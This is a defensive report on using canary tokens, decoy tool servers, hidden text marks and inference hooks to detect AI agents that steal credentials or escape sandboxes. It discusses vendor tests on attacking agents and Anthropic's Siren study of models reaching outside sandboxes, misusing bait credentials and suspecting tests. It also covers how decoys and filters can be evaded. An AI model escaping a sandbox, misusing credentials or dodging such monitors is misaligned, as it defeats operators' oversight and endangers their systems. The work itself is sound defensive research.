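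Zeltser warns in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* that decoy AWS keys from Thinkst, which offers a free token service, can take 2 to 30 minutes to produce an alert because the record passes through Amazon's activity log first. During that time, a thief can use any real keys from the same file.

*Honeypots for AI Agents* describes a faster alternative called Snare, which runs a small script on the local machine when a program asks for the decoy credentials, before any request reaches the cloud. This saves minutes but gives up some protection. An agent that can edit the machine's settings might remove the script, and the script presumably would not run if somebody copied a key and used it on another computer. Operators should therefore plant both kinds of token if they can.

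Grafana Labs points out that an alarm triggered by a token's use still depends on the monitoring service being up. The alarm also identifies only the key and the caller's address, not the agent or the step. Finding the run requires the registry and, if one still exists, a trace.

### Places suited to agents

**Fake credentials in the workspace** are the obvious choice for a coding agent, which may look for a key when it hits a login error. Zeltser suggests adding a fake `[backup]` profile to the real AWS credentials file, or creating a separate file with a name like `credentials.legacy`. Attackers also look elsewhere. For example, the thief hrbrmstr describes requested paths that included settings files for AI coding tools and ordinary password files.

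Which triggers work depends on whether the decoy is planted inside a real file or in a separate one. Anyone who takes the whole real file also takes the decoy, but ordinary programs read that file routinely, so an alarm on reading it would be useless. Nothing legitimate should open a separate decoy file, so an alarm on reading that file is meaningful. But an agent that finds what it is looking for in the real file may never open the decoy.

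**Decoy tool servers.** An agent's settings list the servers from which it can get tools, often through MCP. Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* adds a decoy entry named "vault" to that list. Its server offers two tools that supposedly read secrets from a production vault and query a production database. The server sends an alert whenever a client connects, lists the tools or calls one. The secrets tool returns a fake cloud key, which can itself be a canary token that triggers another alert when used.

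Zeltser distinguishes listing the tools, which shows that somebody is exploring, from calling one, which shows intent and reveals what the caller wanted. The design targets intruders who read the developer's settings, and Zeltser tells the developer to stop their own agent from connecting. An operator who wants to watch their own agent would have to let it connect. Listing would then prove nothing, because harnesses routinely list every server's tools. A call would mean more, but only if the agent's instructions clearly ruled it out. Otherwise the agent could reasonably assume it may use a tool it was given.

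Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a decoy web service for agents exploring a company's network. Thinkst recommends leading agents to it with "breadcrumbs", short text files on shared drives or wikis that describe the service. The service offers to help an agent that finds it and asks questions, such as what the agent plans to do next and which username it is running under. The answers can only serve as leads, because an agent may make them up. In one of Thinkst's examples, the agent invented the fingerprint it gave for its machine's login key.

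Many decoy documents contain a hidden link to an outside server. When a person opens the file in Word, the program fetches the link, which triggers an alert. This works badly for agents, which usually extract the text without loading the link. To detect an agent reading a document, an operator needs either a kernel recorder that watches the file or a unique string in the text that the harness can find.

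A fake database row, such as the hospital's fake patient, would work on an agent that looks up individual records. It would work less well on an agent that produces monthly statistics, because a query over the whole table reads every row, including the fake one. The operator could ignore such queries and raise the alarm only when the fake patient's name appears in the agent's output.

**Web and DNS addresses.** DNS turns a name such as `db.example.com` into a numerical address. An operator can put a unique host name in a settings file as the address of a database that does not exist. Looking up the name triggers the alarm, so the token can work even if a firewall blocks the connection that follows. Decoy web links in documentation are easier to plant but produce the most false alarms, according to Zeltser, because people click on them and automatic indexers follow every link they find.

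An operator can place a fake secret in the agent's standing instructions, which are part of the context window (the text the model receives at each call), and have the harness search every reply and tool argument for it. Because the model always receives the string, an alert is triggered only when the string appears in a reply or tool argument. This helps detect prompt injection that asks an agent to repeat everything it has been told, but it does not detect an agent that steals one particular file.

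Some decoys are also designed to stop the agent. Help Net Security reports on "context bombs" from Tracebit, another company that sells decoys. These are fake secrets containing text that triggers the safeguards of the model reading them, so that it refuses to continue. Tracebit ran attacking agents based on five models in an imitation company network, for a total of 152 runs. The agents completed at least one kind of attack in 91% of runs without a context bomb and 15% of runs with one. Tracebit had not tested models stripped of their safeguards. Thinkst, which has released something similar, doubts that the approach will last because serious attackers will use those models. That objection matters less for a company watching its own agent, since the company chooses the model. However, an honest agent that stumbled on the decoy would stop working too.

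### Marks that survive copying as plain text

A hidden link in a decoy document is lost when somebody copies the document's text into another program. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) describes putting a mark in the text itself using steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content. A filter in front of a language model searches incoming text for the mark and can block the request before the model reads it.

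Each document gets its own identifier:

*identifier = first 16 bytes of HMAC-SHA256(k, file name)*

An HMAC is a fingerprint computed with a secret key, here *k*, so nobody without the key can forge a valid identifier. The file name can be any label unique to the document. Two more bytes store the length, for a total of 18 bytes to hide.

Raz and colleagues hide identifiers in four ways. They replace ordinary spaces with one of four kinds of space that look the same, insert invisible characters between letters, or swap Latin letters for Cyrillic ones that look identical. The fourth way is to have a small language model, GPT-2, write a new document in which the choice of words encodes the identifier. The filter recovers the identifier by running the same model over the text and working out which choice the model made at each point.

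Each mark was tested on 100 documents. In the table, "standard clean-up" means the processing that many websites apply to incoming text, such as replacing unusual characters and collapsing spaces. "Deliberate stripping" means what an attacker who suspects a hidden mark might do to remove it.

| Mark | Copy and paste | Standard clean-up | Deliberate stripping | Paraphrase by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
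| Look-alike spaces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible characters | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyrillic letters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word choice | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Spaces, invisible characters and Cyrillic letters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible characters, Cyrillic letters and word choice | 99% | 99% | 97% | 0% |

The abstract reports full recovery for all methods after standard clean-up, but these detailed results show incomplete recovery for two of the four marks. Combining marks helps only if they fail under different conditions, and a bad combination can make recovery worse. When Raz and colleagues added look-alike spaces to the last combination in the table, recovery after deliberate stripping fell from 97% to zero, because stripping deleted those spaces and the word-choice decoder could no longer parse the text.

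No mark survived a paraphrase. Raz and colleagues argue that rewriting every stolen file would slow an attacker down and might garble the passwords they wanted. This is a reasonable argument for credentials, but a thief who wants the gist of a business plan would lose little by paraphrasing it. An agent that summarises a document also paraphrases it, even if it has no intent to evade detection, and the summary would carry no mark.

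Chance matches are very unlikely. The filter found no valid identifier in 800 checks of unmarked text, and the probability of a random match against ten million registered identifiers is about 3 in 10³². Checking for the first three marks takes less than a millisecond, and the word-choice decoder adds about 0.2 seconds.

Raz and colleagues also ran an experimental ransomware program that uses a language model to write its scripts and judge which files are worth holding to ransom. They gave it 288 files, two of which were potential canaries. Without the filter, it encrypted its targets and wrote a ransom note within three minutes. With the filter, its first request containing a marked file triggered a lockdown before it had encrypted anything, after 63 seconds in one run and 113 in another. These were single runs with unaltered text, and the filter screened requests to the only model the program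 could use. An attacker running a model on their own hardware would bypass the filter.

The system can mark a company's existing documents or generate new decoys. Only the decoys are canary tokens in the strict sense. A mark in a real report is a watermark, and finding it in a model's input indicates a problem only if no one is allowed to give the model that report. If a company's agents read its reports every day, marking real documents would mostly trigger alarms about ordinary work.

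A company can run the filter itself, in a gateway between its harness and the model. The filter would raise an alarm as soon as the agent read a marked decoy, because the decoy's text goes into the model's next input. Hidden marks do not suit short secrets such as access keys, because hiding 18 bytes takes 72 look-alike spaces and a file of keys may not contain that many spaces. A key also doesn't need a hidden mark, since its value is unique.

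### A decoy key in the build repair

Suppose a security engineer prepares for the theft in the build repair a week before it happens. The engineer creates a user with no permissions in the company's cloud account, and an access key for that user. The cloud service recognises the key but grants it no access. The engineer adds the key to `credentials.env` as `BACKUP_ACCESS_KEY`, records the key and the file in the registry, and makes one request with the key to check that the alarm arrives.

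On the day of the repair, the agent copies every line containing an access key, so it takes the decoy along with the real keys. The times after the upload are again invented, based on hrbrmstr's ten seconds and Zeltser's 2 to 30 minutes.

| Time | Event | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10:45:33 | the agent copies the key lines to `/tmp/check.txt` | none, because the build itself reads this file |
| 10:54:50 | the agent uploads the copy to 203.0.113.9 | only if a gateway searches the outgoing data |
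| 10:55:00 | somebody outside tries each key | the cloud service records the use of the decoy |
| 10:57 to 11:25 | the record reaches the monitoring service | the engineer on call receives the alarm |

Detection takes between about 2 and 30 minutes from the upload. The engineer looks up the key in the registry, finds that it was only in `credentials.env` on this machine, and cancels every real key in that file. None of this requires the harness log, but finding the run requires a trace, because several runs may have read the file that week. A kernel recorder's entries would narrow the search to the programs that opened `credentials.env`, and records 530 and 577 would link the copying to the upload.

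If the agent had instead tried the keys itself to get past a login error, the request would have come from the build machine's own address, perhaps within seconds of step 212. The engineer would have reason to suspect an overeager agent, though an intruder on the same machine could have produced the same record.

If the first real key had worked and the thief had tried no others, the decoy would not have triggered an alert. Putting the decoy near the top of the file makes a thief slightly more likely to try it.

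### Keeping tokens in working order

Each token should be planted in only one place. If the engineer had copied the same decoy key to 20 build machines, all 20 would have needed investigating after the alarm. Spitzner likewise suggested in 2003 that each executive's mailbox contain a different fake login, applying the canary trap to honeytokens. Grafana Labs plants one token for its whole GitHub organisation and another in each repository, so that the combination of alarms shows how far an intruder got.

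For agents, a separate token for each run would be better still, because an alarm would then be enough to identify the run, even without a trace. Creating 10,000 cloud keys a month might be impractical, and Grafana Labs warns that token services limit how fast customers can create them. Web addresses and plain strings are easier to create. A harness could compute one from each run's identifier and a secret key, much as Raz and colleagues do for documents. It could then put the token in the workspace before the agent starts.

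Operators should replace a token once it has fired. Grafana Labs advises monitoring the old one, since the thief may use it again or sell it, and giving its replacement a new name that blends in, such as `AWS_API_CREDS`. Tokens that have never fired also need replacing from time to time, because a three-year-old "backup" key looks abandoned or fake if the company changes its real keys every 90 days. Every replacement needs a new registry entry, or operators will trace the next alarm to the wrong place.

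A token that has never fired may be broken. Somebody may have deleted the cloud user, or the alarm may go to the mailbox of an employee who has left. Grafana Labs recommends setting off a few tokens after planting them and checking that the alarm reaches the person who should respond. Testers should wait at least half an hour before concluding that an AWS key token has failed. The registry should record each test, so that nobody mistakes it for an attack or dismisses a real attack as a test.

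Legitimate software must not set off the alarm. Cloud programs often use whatever key they find under a standard name, so if the decoy were in the default profile, the build would set off the alarm. The decoy needs a name that no program looks for automatically. Claude Code has a setting that lists tool servers it should not connect to, and Zeltser uses it to keep the developer's own agent off the decoy server. Backup programs and search indexers will open a decoy file, so an alarm triggered by file reads has to exclude them by name.

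Security tools can set off decoys too. Many companies scan their own code for exposed keys, and some scanners test each key they find, as the intruder's copy of TruffleHog did. The scanner therefore needs a list of decoy keys to skip. That list is in effect a copy of the registry, so the scanner should run on a machine whose files the agents cannot read.

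## How often canary tokens catch an agent

If an alarm arrives half an hour after a theft, a company can still cancel the stolen keys, but it would rather stop the agent as soon as the agent touches a decoy. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published a study of honeytokens with this aim on 3 December 2026. The team combines decoys with a mechanism called an inference hook, and reports that together they can detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or escape their sandbox (the environment meant to confine them). How often this works depends on how often agents touch a decoy and how often the alarm then works.

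### Stopping the agent with an inference hook

An inference hook is a check that runs just before inference, the computation that turns a model's input into a reply. According to *Inference hooks*, Anthropic's documentation for this Claude Enterprise feature, when a user submits a prompt, Anthropic sends the conversation transcript to a server that the customer or its security supplier runs. The server returns "allow" or "deny", and a denied request never reaches the model.

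The Next Web's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* reports that the check also covers the results of tool calls. So the customer's server can search each new result for a decoy before the model receives it. If the server finds one and returns "deny", the agent cannot choose another action.

In the build repair, suppose the command at step 212 prints the key lines as well as copying them. The harness adds the printed text, which includes the decoy `BACKUP_ACCESS_KEY`, to the model's input for step 213. The server finds the decoy and denies the request, about nine minutes before the upload would have happened. Checking the model's input for the decoy should also cause fewer false alarms than an alarm on opening the file, because a project-wide search opens the file but usually prints only the matching lines.

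The hook would fail if the command copied the keys without printing them, because the decoy would never enter the transcript. It would also act too late if the agent read and uploaded the file in one command. Teleskope, a data-security company, notes that the hook does not inspect the model's replies, so the harness would run that command before the next check.

Teleskope adds that the hook doesn't cover programs that call Anthropic's models directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. An operator that uses its own harness would have to build a similar check into it. The server also can't remove the decoy from a request and let the rest through, so a false alarm stops a well-behaved agent's work.

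The later steps of a long run could also go unchecked. MintMCP, which sells a compatible server, warns that a request can pass unchecked if it exceeds the size limit or the connection fails, unless the customer has chosen to block such requests. Later steps have the largest inputs, so they are the most likely to exceed the limit. After repeated failures, Anthropic's software can also stop sending requests to the server until an administrator intervenes.

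Anthropic runs the check in its own infrastructure, not on the user's device, so an agent could not remove it the way it might remove a local script like Snare's.

### The chance of picking a decoy

Chauhan and Revankar give a simple formula for how often a decoy catches a thief. Suppose an agent can read *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, cannot tell them apart, and takes one at random. Let *b* be the miss rate, meaning the chance that no alarm goes off even though the agent took a decoy. Then:

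*chance of detection = k ÷ (m + k) × (1 − b)*

With four real credentials, six decoys and a miss rate of 0.1, the agent picks a decoy 60% of the time, and the alarm works in 90% of those cases:

*6 ÷ 10 × 0.9 = 0.54*

Juels and Rivest's figure for honeywords is the same formula with *m* = 1, *k* = 19 and no misses.

Adding decoys raises the chance that the agent picks one but doesn't change the miss rate, *b*. Chauhan and Revankar stress that if an agent leaks one string and it is a decoy, the chance of detection is 1 − *b*, however many other decoys there are. With *b* at 0.1, detection can never exceed 90%. Even to make the agent pick a decoy 90% of the time, an operator with four real keys would need 36 decoys, and that many would look odd in a settings file.

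Detection improves quickly if the agent tries more than one credential. Ten credentials form 45 different pairs, and only six of those pairs consist of two real ones. If the agent tries two different credentials and the alarm never fails, the chance of detection is:

*1 − 6 ÷ 45 ≈ 0.87*

The next table extends this calculation, again with no misses.

| Different credentials tried | Four real, one decoy | Four real, six decoys |
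|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 40% | 87% |
| 3 | 60% | 97% |
| 4 | 80% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

A thief who tries every stolen key will therefore set off the alarm even if only one is a decoy. But an agent that is only trying to get past a login error may stop at the first key that works. It is then no more likely to be caught than an agent that tries only one key, because a real key ends its search and a decoy sets off the alarm immediately. In the example with six decoys, detection stays at 60% instead of rising to 87%.

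Misses reduce these figures by an amount that depends on their cause. If the miss rate is 0.1 and the agent tries two credentials whether or not the first works, detection is about 81% when each alarm fails independently. It is 78% when one fault silences every alarm, such as a notification address that nobody reads any more. The difference is small here, but with a shared fault, no number of attempts can raise detection above 90%.

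### When the agent can recognise the real key

The formula assumes that the agent cannot tell real credentials from decoys. Chauhan and Revankar warn that the benefit of decoys can collapse if something in the environment shows which credential is real. In the build repair, the agent opened the build settings at step 211. If those settings show that the build uses `DEPLOY_KEY`, an agent looking for a working key has no reason to try any other. The chance of picking a decoy is then zero, however many the operator planted. If the agent noticed the clue in half of all runs, detection in the first example would fall from 54% to 27%.

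This is hard to avoid because legitimate software also needs a way to identify the right key. Chauhan and Revankar store the real credentials separately for the software that runs the tools, and put the decoys in the text that the model receives. If an operator keeps every real key out of the agent's reach, *m* is zero, any key the agent takes is a decoy, and detection depends only on the miss rate. Keeping real keys out of reach is worthwhile even without decoys because it also prevents their theft.

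A thief may also be able to check whether a key is a decoy without setting off the alarm. In *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, Zeltser warns that researchers have catalogued recognisable features of Thinkst-hosted decoys, and suggests that operators with a lot at stake host their own. Such checking also works on whole decoy systems, and *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) cites work by Vetterl and Clayton that identified 7,605 of them across the internet.

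Gans, an economist, analyses what happens when an intruder can pay for a check. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an intruder gains 10 from using a real key and loses 10 from using a decoy. A perfect check that raises no alarm costs 3. If half the keys are decoys, using one blindly is worth nothing on average:

*0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0*

Checking first and using only real keys is worth more:

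*0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2*

The intruder will therefore check every key, and no decoy will raise an alarm. If the defender cuts the share of decoys to 30%, both options are worth 4 and the intruder no longer has a reason to prefer checking. Planting more decoys is therefore not always better.

Gans shows that intruders' ability to check for decoys can hurt the defender even if no intruder uses it, because the defender has already had to reduce the share of decoys. In some conditions, easier checking reduces the number of alarms without reducing attacks on real resources, so a security team could mistake a fall in alarms for a fall in intrusions.

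This mathematical model describes an intruder who weighs the consequences before acting, whereas an overeager build agent might simply try whatever it finds. The model probably applies better to an outsider who receives the stolen keys and knows that many companies plant decoys.

### Decoys generated from character statistics

Decoys made from a template can be easy to recognise because they may share an unusual prefix, have the wrong length or fail a checksum (a few characters computed from the rest of the key). DP-HONEY, the decoy generator in Chauhan and Revankar's prototype, learns from real examples what each type of credential looks like.

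For each format, it counts how often each character follows another, then uses those counts to build a decoy one character at a time. If *f* follows *x* 3% of the time in real keys, it will do so at about the same rate in the decoys. These counts cannot capture a checksum that depends on the whole key, so a format with such a checksum would need an extra step.

DP-HONEY also adds random noise to the counts before generating decoys. The noise provides differential privacy (the "DP" in the name), a formal limit on how much any one real credential can influence the generator. This makes a decoy less likely to reveal part of a real key. It does not guarantee that the decoy looks real, so Chauhan and Revankar test that separately with statistical checks and a small neural network trained to distinguish decoys from real credentials.

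The prototype must then recognise a decoy in the model's output. A search for the exact string needs no threshold, but a detector that also accepts partial or altered copies needs one to set how close a match must be. Chauhan and Revankar set this threshold with split conformal prediction. They run the detector on a set of harmless outputs and place the threshold so that only a chosen share score above it. With 1,000 harmless outputs and a target of 1%, about ten would score above the threshold.

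New harmless outputs should then cause false alarms at no more than about the same rate, if they come from the same mix of work. An operator who calibrated the detector on build repairs and then gave the agent database work could no longer rely on that limit. A target of 1% per output is also too loose for a run with 400 outputs, because it allows an average of about four false alarms per run.

DP-HONEY achieved precision and recall of 1.000 on what Chauhan and Revankar call a small scenario set. Perfect scores on a small set are weak evidence, because even a detector that caught 30 out of 30 leaks could have a true recall as low as about 90%. DP-HONEY also scored perfectly without the calibrated threshold, so this test cannot show that calibration improves detection. Calibration did raise coverage (in this method, normally the share of harmless outputs below the threshold) from 0.984 to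 0.998, above the target of 0.99.

A broader test in the same study gave much worse results. A detector that searched the model's text for decoys caught only 30% of prompt-injection attacks from public benchmarks. Adding a filter on the model's input raised this to 82%, but the combination also flagged 15% of harmless prompts. A detector based on honeytokens caught three of the 50 synthetic conversations with slow leaks (6%).

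The attacker may have obtained a real key instead of a decoy, or the model may have encoded the decoy so that the search missed it. The overall figure of 30% does not separate these two causes. More decoys would help with the first, and a better detector would help with the second. Neither would help with the upload in the build repair, because the search, like NIMBUS, misses tool calls.

The search for decoys raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. The true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 false alarms in 100,000 prompts, but this is a better result than most trajectory detectors achieve.

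### Vendors' tests on attacking agents

Two companies that sell decoys report that their decoys catch every agent. One is Tracebit, whose 152 runs with "context bombs" also tested whether the decoys raised an alarm. Help Net Security reports that they did in all cases. However, some of the runs used a version of the imitation network with no decoys, so fewer than 152 could have raised an alarm. If only half could, or 76, the true detection rate could be as low as about 96%.

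Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, published in November 2026, describes a newer test in more detail. ARTEX is software that lets an attacker give a goal to a team of AI agents and leave them to pursue it. Tracebit planted nine decoys containing context bombs in its imitation network and ran a modified version of ARTEX there with six models. The agents touched at least one decoy in all 59 runs, so the true rate for this set-up is probably at least 95%.

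The table below shows how soon this happened. An objective here means a confirmed success for the attacker, such as gaining access to protected data.

| Model | Median time to first decoy | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective, in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
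| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | none |

These times suggest that a defender would often have had ten minutes or more to respond. Ordinary decoys would probably give less time, because the context bombs were also meant to obstruct the agents, and an unobstructed agent would presumably have reached an objective sooner. Agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without decoys, compared with 11 of 59 runs with them.

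One of the nine traps was a fake security report that falsely described vulnerable resources as honeypots. An agent that believed the report would avoid the real weaknesses, much as an agent that reads the build settings can avoid the decoy keys. Tracebit's overall figures do not show how much this trap contributed.

Thinkst says that agents running on a range of models fell for its decoy web service "100% of the time" on its internal test networks. This claim is harder to assess because Thinkst doesn't give the number of runs, and success with an interactive service is little evidence of how well a silent key in a file would work.

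Evidence from outside the vendors' own tests is consistent with their results but does not supply a rate. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, reports luring and exposing attacking agents with honeytokens designed for language models. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports a case from Amazon's network of decoy servers. An intruder read the tool list of a fake MCP server, took 348 milliseconds to pick out the tool that supplied fake cloud credentials, and tried the credentials within ten seconds. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. Amazon has moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent. But decoy servers record only the intruders who touch them, so such cases cannot show how many others avoided them.

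### What carries over to an organisation's own agent

The agents in the vendors' tests were looking for a way into a network, so they touched most of the assets. A screenshot in Tracebit's article shows that ARTEX had tested 248 of 349 assets. If nine decoys lay at random among 349 assets, an agent that touched 248 of them would miss all nine in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. An agent that opened just one asset it didn't need would touch a decoy about 2.6% of the time (9 in 349).

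The build agent is much closer to the second case, because it has a narrow task and reads one file that it should have left alone. Good placement can improve on the 2.6%, since an agent that needs a key is far more likely to open a file called `credentials.env` than a random file. But the operator has to guess correctly where the agent will look, whereas in the vendors' tests almost any attractive location would probably have worked.

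A prompt injection can make the company's own agent behave more like an attacker. If the hidden instruction tells the agent to send the whole credentials file, the agent sends the decoy key too, and an outsider who tries every key will trigger its alert. But if the instruction names one real key, the decoy won't detect the theft. The attacker would need to know the key's name in advance, which is plausible when a popular tool always uses the same name.

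An agent that oversteps on its own initiative may never use what it finds. ETV Bharat reports that in Anthropic's Siren test, models on routine tasks often looked outside their sandbox but rarely misused what they found. An alarm that fires only when an agent uses a token would miss most of those cases, though one that fires when the agent reads it would catch more.

The speed of detection should carry over better than the detection rate. A cloud service records the use of a decoy key, and an inference hook searches for a decoy's value, in the same way whether the caller is a hostile agent, an overeager one or a person. *Honeypots for AI Agents* describes an agent's telltale behaviour as access to resources "it was never explicitly directed to use", which applies to a company's own agents as well as to intruders.

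The vendors' tests provide almost no evidence about false alarms, because every agent in them was attacking and no honest agent could touch a decoy by accident. Suppose that decoys catch 54% of the bad runs in the earlier example, which had ten bad runs in 100,000. They would then raise 5.4 true alarms on average. If one harmless run in 100,000 touches a decoy, there is about one false alarm, and 84% of alarms are true. If one in 10,000 does, there are about ten false alarms, and 35% of alarms are true. If 1% do, perhaps because agents often print whole settings files while looking for an error, there are about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 0.5% of alarms are true.

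A company can measure both rates on its own agents. To measure false alarms, it can plant the decoys and let the agents do their ordinary work. MintMCP recommends starting an inference hook in "shadow mode", which records each verdict without blocking anything. Those records would show how often honest agents touch a decoy.

To measure detection, the company can plant hidden instructions and obstacles that tempt the agent to overstep in copies of real tasks, then count how many of the resulting unauthorised actions raise an alarm. It should count actions caused by prompt injection separately from the agent's own oversteps, because decoys may catch nearly all of one kind and few of the other. It also needs a complete trace of each test run, or the count will miss unauthorised actions that avoided every decoy.

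## What a fired canary proves and what silence does not

A company that plants decoys will want to draw two conclusions from them. If an alarm fires, an agent has misbehaved. If no alarm fires, the agents are sound. The argument for these conclusions has three premises:

1. No authorised task touches the decoy.
2. The agent cannot tell the decoy from the real thing.
3. The misbehaviour that the company fears would touch the decoy.

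A fired canary proves misbehaviour only if no authorised task touches the decoy. Silence is evidence of good behaviour only if a misbehaving agent would look for credentials and could not tell the decoy from the real ones. Such an agent would probably set off the alarm, but silence still isn't proof, because an agent that takes one key out of several may happen to take a real one.

The conclusions drawn from a canary's alert and from its silence rest on different premises, so a decoy can support one and not the other. A fake key in a folder that nothing ever opens would almost never cause a false alarm, but its silence would not be evidence that the agent had behaved well.

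### Honest agents that touch decoys

Programs doing authorised work can come across a decoy even though the operator has decided that it has no legitimate use. Some writers rule this out by definition. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026), for example, calls any interaction with a genuine decoy "an unambiguous policy violation". An operator can exclude backup programs, search indexers and secret scanners by name. Excluding the agents is harder, because the operator planted the decoy to watch them, and an honest agent that searches widely may also open it.

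Anthropic's Siren evaluation gives some idea of how widely agents search. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something useful outside. The 26 sandboxes ranged from light separation on one machine to full virtual machines. Each had a wrong setting or a publicly known vulnerability that was easy to find, so the test measured a model's willingness to leave more than its ability to. Each ran inside a second, secure sandbox with no internet connection.

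The tasks were ordinary system maintenance, some of which a model could not finish without leaving the sandbox. The bait outside was something that would have helped with the task, such as an important file, a login credential or an imitation web service. The scenarios also included tempting text, such as a request to search thoroughly, a reminder of what was at stake or a deadline, but none of it gave permission to leave. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), Claude generated and tested these texts, and AI judges rejected any that were unrealistic or amounted to permission. There were more than 1,700 scenarios, and six models attempted them without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

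O'Rahilly and Kaviani counted a model as having "reached outside" if it accessed, tried to access or looked at something beyond the sandbox. They counted it as having "used" the bait if it did something with what it found, and called this "misaligned use" if no reasonable reading of the scenario allowed it.

The four newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate of misaligned use was much higher for two older models, at 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case, in which the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, having concluded that its task allows this. Misaligned use therefore need not involve an intent to harm.

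If a company set an alarm on bait like this to fire whenever an agent reached outside, it would fire 210 to 320 times in 1,000 Siren scenarios with a recent model, but only 6 to 16 scenarios would involve misaligned use. At most about 8% of the alarms (16 in 210) would therefore come from a run with misuse. Anthropic says these rates do not estimate how often agents reach outside in real use, where the tasks are less tempting. The share of alarms that involve misuse might also differ there.

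Operators therefore need separate alarms for reaching a decoy and for misusing it. If an agent has only opened a decoy file, someone can read the trace that day to find out why. If somebody has tried the decoy key, the engineer on call should cancel the real keys beside it at once. The two events are easy to confuse. A Russian news article, *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), presents the misuse rates as rates of attempts to leave the sandbox, which makes the recent models look at least 13 times more cautious than they were.

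Sometimes an alarm showing that an agent reached something it shouldn't have is enough to justify a strong response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check in its own test environments for models that aggressively probe the environment or try to escape it, or that unexpectedly get internet access. The check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This seems right for tests of hacking ability, where an escape could do serious damage and an interrupted run loses little work. But a company that ended a build repair whenever the agent looked in the wrong folder would lose a lot of legitimate work.

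### Making an alarm mean more

The wording of the scenarios may explain some of the reaching in Siren. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also ran versions with some or all of the tempting text removed. Head Topics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* reports that phrases about searching widely or about permissions may have led models outside. Developers often write such phrases. If the developer in the build repair had told the agent to "look everywhere for the cause", an agent that printed the whole credentials file would arguably have done what the developer asked, so a reviewer needs to read the request before interpreting the alarm.

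In one version of the test, models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when their standing instructions described it and gave six rules. These included not using credentials unrelated to the task, and stopping to tell someone if the task required access the model did not have. With these instructions, the recent models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, though Mythos 5 still did in nearly a quarter.

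If an operator gives agents explicit rules about which kinds of file are off limits, fewer honest agents will access a decoy by accident. An alarm also becomes stronger evidence, because an agent that opens a forbidden file has broken an explicit rule and nobody has to argue about what its user meant. The rules can describe the forbidden kinds of file without revealing that any of them is a decoy.

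O'Rahilly and Kaviani also gave models a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox, which lowered the share of scenarios in which they reached outside by 7 to 33 percentage points. With a second tool, which showed whether another model had already reported the flaw, recent models reached outside in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios. A reporting tool would be useful alongside decoys because if an honest agent finds the backup key and reports it, a reviewer can match the report to the alarm and close the case quickly. An alarm with no report deserves more attention, although a deceptive agent could file a report to look honest.

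The third measure was Claude Code's automatic check, which blocked the first command aimed at the bait in 96% to 100% of cases when the researchers replayed the episodes of misuse. Clubic notes that they had tuned the check on the same episodes, so it may do worse on new ones. The test covered only shell commands, and Claude Code's own file-reading tools still skip the check. An alarm triggered by opening a decoy file could cover part of that gap.

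With all three measures, misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. However, the measures also lowered two models' completion rates by about nine percentage points on tasks that did not require leaving the sandbox. Anthropic warns that the measures do not replace fixing the sandbox.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that recognises a decoy can leave it alone and misbehave elsewhere. In Siren, Sonnet 5.5 raised the possibility of a test in its written reasoning in 67% of scenarios. The four recent models did so in 43% to 67% of scenarios, and the two older models in 29% and 36%. These figures may understate how often the models suspected a test, because a model can suspect one without writing it down.

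The newest models were therefore both the most suspicious and the best behaved. Perhaps they behaved well because they thought somebody was watching, in which case their low misuse rates would be weak evidence that they behave well when unwatched. Or training may have produced both the suspicion and the good behaviour. O'Rahilly and Kaviani do not know which explanation is right. They attribute part of the improvement to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but say this does not fully explain the Mythos 5.2 result.

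According to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты*, however, O'Rahilly said that other experiments at Anthropic suggest Claude may keep to its limits better when it believes a situation is real. If so, Siren might make the models look worse than they are. But this finding is tentative and concerns only one company's models, so it may not hold for others.

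Suspecting a test is also different from recognising a decoy, and decoys in real work probably arouse less suspicion than staged tests do. Everything around the bait in Siren was artificial, so a model could have found clues anywhere that it was being tested. In the build repair, the project and the other keys are real, and the only fake item is one line in a settings file.

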